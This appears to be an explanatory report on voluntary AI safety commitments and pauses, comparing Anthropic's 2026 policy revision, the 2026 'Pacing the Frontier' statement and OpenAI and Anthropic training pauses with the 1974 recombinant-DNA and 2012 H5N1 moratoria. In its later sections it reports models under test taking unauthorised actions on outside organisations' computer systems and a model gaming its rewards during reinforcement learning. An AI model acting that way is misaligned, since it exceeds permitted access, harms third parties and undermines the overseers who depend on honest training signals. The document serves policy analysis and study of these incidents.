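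The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

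Companies did worst on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right. With three indicators, the 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each, so the other two companies that scored anything got one each, for a total of eight points, or 17 per cent.

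The scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such material passed automatically.

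Even a perfect score would not have shown that the commitments changed anything, because a company may already have been testing its models before 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently after signing. The companies had not promised the White House any restraint in training, so the scores could not have shown that either.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

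Anthropic's promise of September 2023 was more demanding, and it lasted 29 months. In a post explaining why it had rewritten the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the old version had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, including automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also said it had put the level 3 protections into effect for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original. The lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 were small, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

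The thresholds proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

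The same problem arose with AI that could do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the measures the company would take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommended for the entire industry but said it could not commit to following unilaterally. The new policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. It also replaced the threshold for entry-level research with a higher one, AI that could compress two years of recent progress into one year.

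Anthropic's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Pausing alone was also the worst outcome in both games described earlier. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

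Anthropic gave other reasons too. It said that its uncertain test results made a poor case for persuading anyone else to act, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

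The argument about competitors reversed Anthropic's earlier position. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic also gave up the promise before keeping it required a serious sacrifice. It acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had not yet arisen.

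Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It also says it will delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, until it has matched their safety measures. This is close to the conditional offer that no frontier developer is known to have made in 2023. But "highly capable" is a very high bar, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor has poor safeguards.

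Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were initially negative about the change but later viewed it somewhat more favourably. They accept that the collective action problem is real and point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted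 that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt.

Williams and Freund still saw drawbacks to the change. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. The new policy relies on regular risk reports, which Anthropic mostly writes and judges itself. Anthropic could release a model even after reporting that the risk was unacceptably high. Williams and Freund also worried that companies that had copied the original policy would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. They argued that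 if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Under the commitments, companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. But the companies' promise not to develop such models did not depend on what their competitors did.

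In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though it was no longer obliged to. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. The same month, Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

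## When have voluntary calls for a halt been followed?

Biologists have stopped experiments at colleagues' request at least twice, in 1974 and 2012. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, though it is less clear that any request influenced them much.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In its 2023 FAQ, the Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for the pause it proposed. The conference was about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that bacteria would take up such DNA and copy it as they multiplied. Much of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might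 escape and infect people.

In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, led a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences. That July, he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg had put off an experiment of this second type in 1971 after other biologists objected. His group also urged caution about inserting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask anyone to stop doing it.

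Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who invented the recombinant DNA technique, both signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, so they were asking for limits on their own work. An equivalent letter in 2023 would have been signed by Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

The scientists asked to stop worked in a fairly small number of university and public laboratories. They had no legal duty to comply, and nobody inspected them, but the moratorium held for seven months and no breach has come to light. Complying may have been easier for academic biologists than it would be for an AI company. Biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, which would have revealed a breach, whereas a company can profit from a model without disclosing when it trained it.

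Berg's group had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, so researchers had reason to think that the halt would end and that the rules replacing it would apply to their rivals too. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They wanted the most dangerous experiments to stay off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

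The institute overstated the moratorium when it wrote that scientists had halted experiments using recombinant-DNA technology, because they had deferred two types of experiment and continued with others. It also suggested that stepping back can speed up later progress by building trust between scientists and the public. Biotechnology did flourish after Asilomar, but it might have done so without the moratorium.

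Very little money was at stake in 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. An episode from 1977 hints at how commercial rivalry might have weakened the moratorium. Researchers at Boyer's university were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, and they used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. This broke the guidelines, even though a funder backed them. The researchers later destroyed the material, and *Science* reported the breach.

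### The pause on H5N1 experiments

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the results without the key details.

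On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on any work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The signatories included the heads of the main laboratories doing these experiments, so the statement was more a joint announcement than an appeal. The pressure to stop came from biosecurity experts and the public. The researchers presented the pause as time to explain why the work was useful and to discuss it at an international meeting.

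The researchers planned to pause for 60 days but waited a year, because governments had not decided on conditions for the work when the 60 days ran out. In January 2013 they declared the pause over in countries that had decided. The United States had not, so scientists who worked there or had American funding, including Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams, were to wait until it did. The US government published its funding rules the following month. Both teams' papers had come out during the pause, which applied only to new experiments.

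Funders had more influence here than in 1974, since a laboratory that depends on grants cannot easily resume without the funder's consent. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It kept the funding ban until December 2017, about three times as long as the voluntary pause. The large AI developers of 2023 had no funder asking them to wait, and OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, wanted models sooner.

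The 2012 pause is also relevant because it was unclear how long the 2023 pause was meant to last. The flu researchers set an end date for their pause but then extended it while they waited for rules, so companies had a precedent if they feared that an AI pause would be extended too.

### A statement that did not ask for a pause

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

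The signatories described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask any company to slow down, but they wanted to be able to slow down later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, two of the three DeepMind researchers among the prominent signatories of the 2023 letter, signed this one too. The total soon passed 1,200. Using LinkedIn's staff numbers, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's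 employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's signed on the first day. Mowshowitz noticed that the company formerly called xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. No frontier developer had done either for the 2023 letter. But the 2023 signatories had asked companies to pause training, while the 2026 signatories asked Washington to build something. Mowshowitz approved of the statement's vagueness because people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all sign. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that regards advanced AI as likely to be catastrophic, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". Both were describing how an appeal can attract more senior signatories by demanding less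 of them.

Berg and his colleagues had asked for a halt that they could begin themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the AI executives could do the same: "They could just stop," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories had already answered in their statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

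### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI described its response to its July incident. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning now lets models practise long tasks with real tools, so a badly contained model can do damage during training. OpenAI gave no dates for this pause, but it must have fallen between the incident and the report.

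Anthropic's account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), followed on 31 August. The company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks on unreleased models. An environment is a practice setting with its own tasks, tools and rewards, and a developer can switch one off while training continues in others. Anthropic did not say how much of its training took place in the paused environments.

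| Company | What it stopped | For how long | State when the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advanced models running code or internet tools on research clusters | Varied | Some work restarted, some still waiting for changes |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | On hold on 18 August |
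| Anthropic | Outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | Restarted under new rules |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Mostly restarted; some still off on 31 August |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported stopping pretraining, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. These pauses were narrower than the one the 2023 letter asked for. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* said of both companies that "neither is stopping".

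The pauses were also short. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, two weeks of growth come to about 6 per cent. But OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work as a whole, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its largest run may have been on hold for much longer than two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so development of its Astra models had progressed by then, but the release doesn't show when the postponed run began or whether it produced that model.

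Anthropic also disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, but did not freeze training. Staff used the time to rebuild the software and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or tasks that could be won by cheating. The freeze came before both the July disclosures and the statement, and Anthropic described it publicly only in August. OpenAI, Google or others could have had similar interruptions in 2023 that never became public.

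### Was it the statement or the incidents?

Some people in the industry credited the statement. Roon, a commentator who had signed it and whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The statement is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's pause, which began before the statement could have had much public effect. Axios reported just after the statement's release that, by Altman's account, the security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Mowshowitz, writing the day after the release, cited a recent podcast in which Altman had said that OpenAI had at least partly stopped. The statement could have had some influence before its release, because signatures had been circulating privately and OpenAI had worked on the text, but the text contained no request for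 a pause.

Both companies also gave the incidents as their reason for pausing, and their use of the time to repair particular faults is consistent with that. OpenAI hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it tests models. A company worried about the speed of AI progress in general would have had less reason to restart once the repairs were done.

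OpenAI's second stated reason was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Nolan had reported in July that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. That pledge may have contributed to the pause, particularly the hold on the largest run. It can't be the full explanation, because Altman had already spoken of a pause before 7 August, the date OpenAI gives for its finding about Astra. Anthropic paused without any such obligation, having in February dropped its own promise to pause.

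Comparing companies can't separate the two explanations, the statement and the incidents. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the statement, and neither company reported a training pause that summer, which counts against the statement as the cause. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the July disclosures, were also the companies that endorsed the statement and supplied most of the signatures. The case for the incidents therefore rests on the timing and the companies' stated reasons.

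The statement may have affected how the companies talked about their measures. OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August report, and Anthropic distinguished in its report between pacing inside one company and pacing across the industry. Without the statement, they might have described the same measures as routine security work or kept quiet about some of them. The incidents probably helped prompt the statement. It came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Nolan said the wave of incidents had prompted it, although Anthropic had been calling for a way to pause since June.

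### Did the two companies coordinate?

Neither company claimed to have done so. Anthropic classified its own measures as pacing within a company and wrote that pacing across the field would require government and industry to coordinate. The two pauses differed in scope and length, and the companies announced them 13 days apart.

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic found three incidents and on 30 July encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could also know from Altman's remarks that its main rival had stopped some training. A pause of its own would then have put it at less of a disadvantage, even without an agreement, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that this was a factor in its decision.

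There is some weak evidence of private contact. The Business Index's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026), a newsletter article of 16 September, claimed that the three companies had admitted to weeks of talks about safety rules, which could have begun in August. But talking about rules is not the same as agreeing to stop training on the same dates. Even the customers who sued the companies that month, accusing them of an illegal slowdown, dated most of the alleged coordination to 12 September.

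### The attempt at a joint slowdown

On that day Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these steps.

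Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival laboratories publicly agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman and Hassabis also endorsed the direction. Their attitude had changed since 2023, but none of the four named a speed, a date or a training run that he would postpone if the others did. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

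David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they had only wanted regulation that suited them. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators and did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

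A joint slowdown raised legal questions that a unilateral one did not. On 18 September, four customers who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argued that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly leave customers with less for their money. On their reading of the law, a company may pause by itself, which is when pausing puts it at the greatest disadvantage, but may not arrange for its competitors to pause too. The lawsuit doesn't show that this reading is right, but it does show that the legal risk was real.

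According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. By contrast, the NIH responded to the biologists' 1974 request by setting up the committee they asked for.

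In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories on 4 September to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The lawmakers had no power to exempt anyone from federal competition law.

On 29 September, six of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, but audits and oversight do not in themselves limit how fast companies develop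 AI.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. By early December the companies had announced no joint limit on training, and none had publicly committed to stopping a particular training run if its rivals did the same.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control them, published analyses of what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Anthropic also arranged a review by METR. While gathering records for that review in August, Anthropic found test transcripts that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These reviews covered the models' behaviour, however. Nobody outside the companies has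 published a check on what training stopped or for how long, so the lengths in the table above come from the companies themselves.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that he welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The embedded evaluators could eventually supply part of the verification, since they would be inside the companies and could see training logs.

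### How the cases compare

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1, 2012–13 | Pause letter, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Insiders | Insiders, under outside pressure | Mostly outsiders | Insiders | Nobody, as far as the reports show |
| Defined activity | Two types of experiment | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Training "more powerful than GPT-4", with no number | No halt requested | Parts of reinforcement learning and testing |
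| Actors who had to stop | A fairly small number of laboratories | A few dozen researchers | Two or three companies at first | None | One company each |
| Visible harm beforehand | None | None from these experiments | None on the scale the signatories feared | Unauthorised actions by models | Unauthorised actions by models |
| Commercial cost | Very low | Very low | Potentially high, especially for Google | None from signing | Weeks of delay |
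| Means of checking | No inspectors, but results had to be published | The same, plus funders | None | None | The companies' own reports |
| Result | Held for seven months | Held for a year | No developer stopped because of it | No joint mechanism by December 2026 | Partial, mostly over within weeks |

The two biology cases share almost every feature that might explain their success. Insiders called for the halt, the activity was narrow, little money was at stake, anyone who broke the halt would have revealed it by publishing, and public funders were ready with rules. None of these conditions held for the 2023 letter. With so few cases, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most, or whether a letter signed by Altman and Hassabis would have succeeded despite the money at stake.

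In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter that helped bring about the recombinant-DNA moratorium, joined other scientists in urging colleagues to strongly discourage attempts to create babies with heritable genetic changes. The request was narrow and came from insiders. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Most scientists had held back, but one exception was enough to produce the outcome the appeal was meant to prevent. People remember the successful appeals, so a fair survey would need many more cases, including appeals that everyone ignored and later forgot.

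Even one case can show that a halt doesn't require visible harm, and nobody had been hurt by recombinant DNA when the biologists stopped. AI companies with billions of dollars at stake may stop only after visible harm, but the only evidence for that is two pauses from the same summer. These hardly count as independent cases, because the second followed a search prompted by the first company's disclosure.

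Changes in the models also weaken the comparison between 2023 and 2026. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so there was no good use for the time. The 2023 signatories did propose using it to write shared safety protocols. Still, the biologists had laboratories to seal in 1975, and OpenAI and Anthropic had faulty test systems to repair in 2026. No one had shown the companies a fault of that kind in 2023, so it is unknown whether they would have stopped for one.
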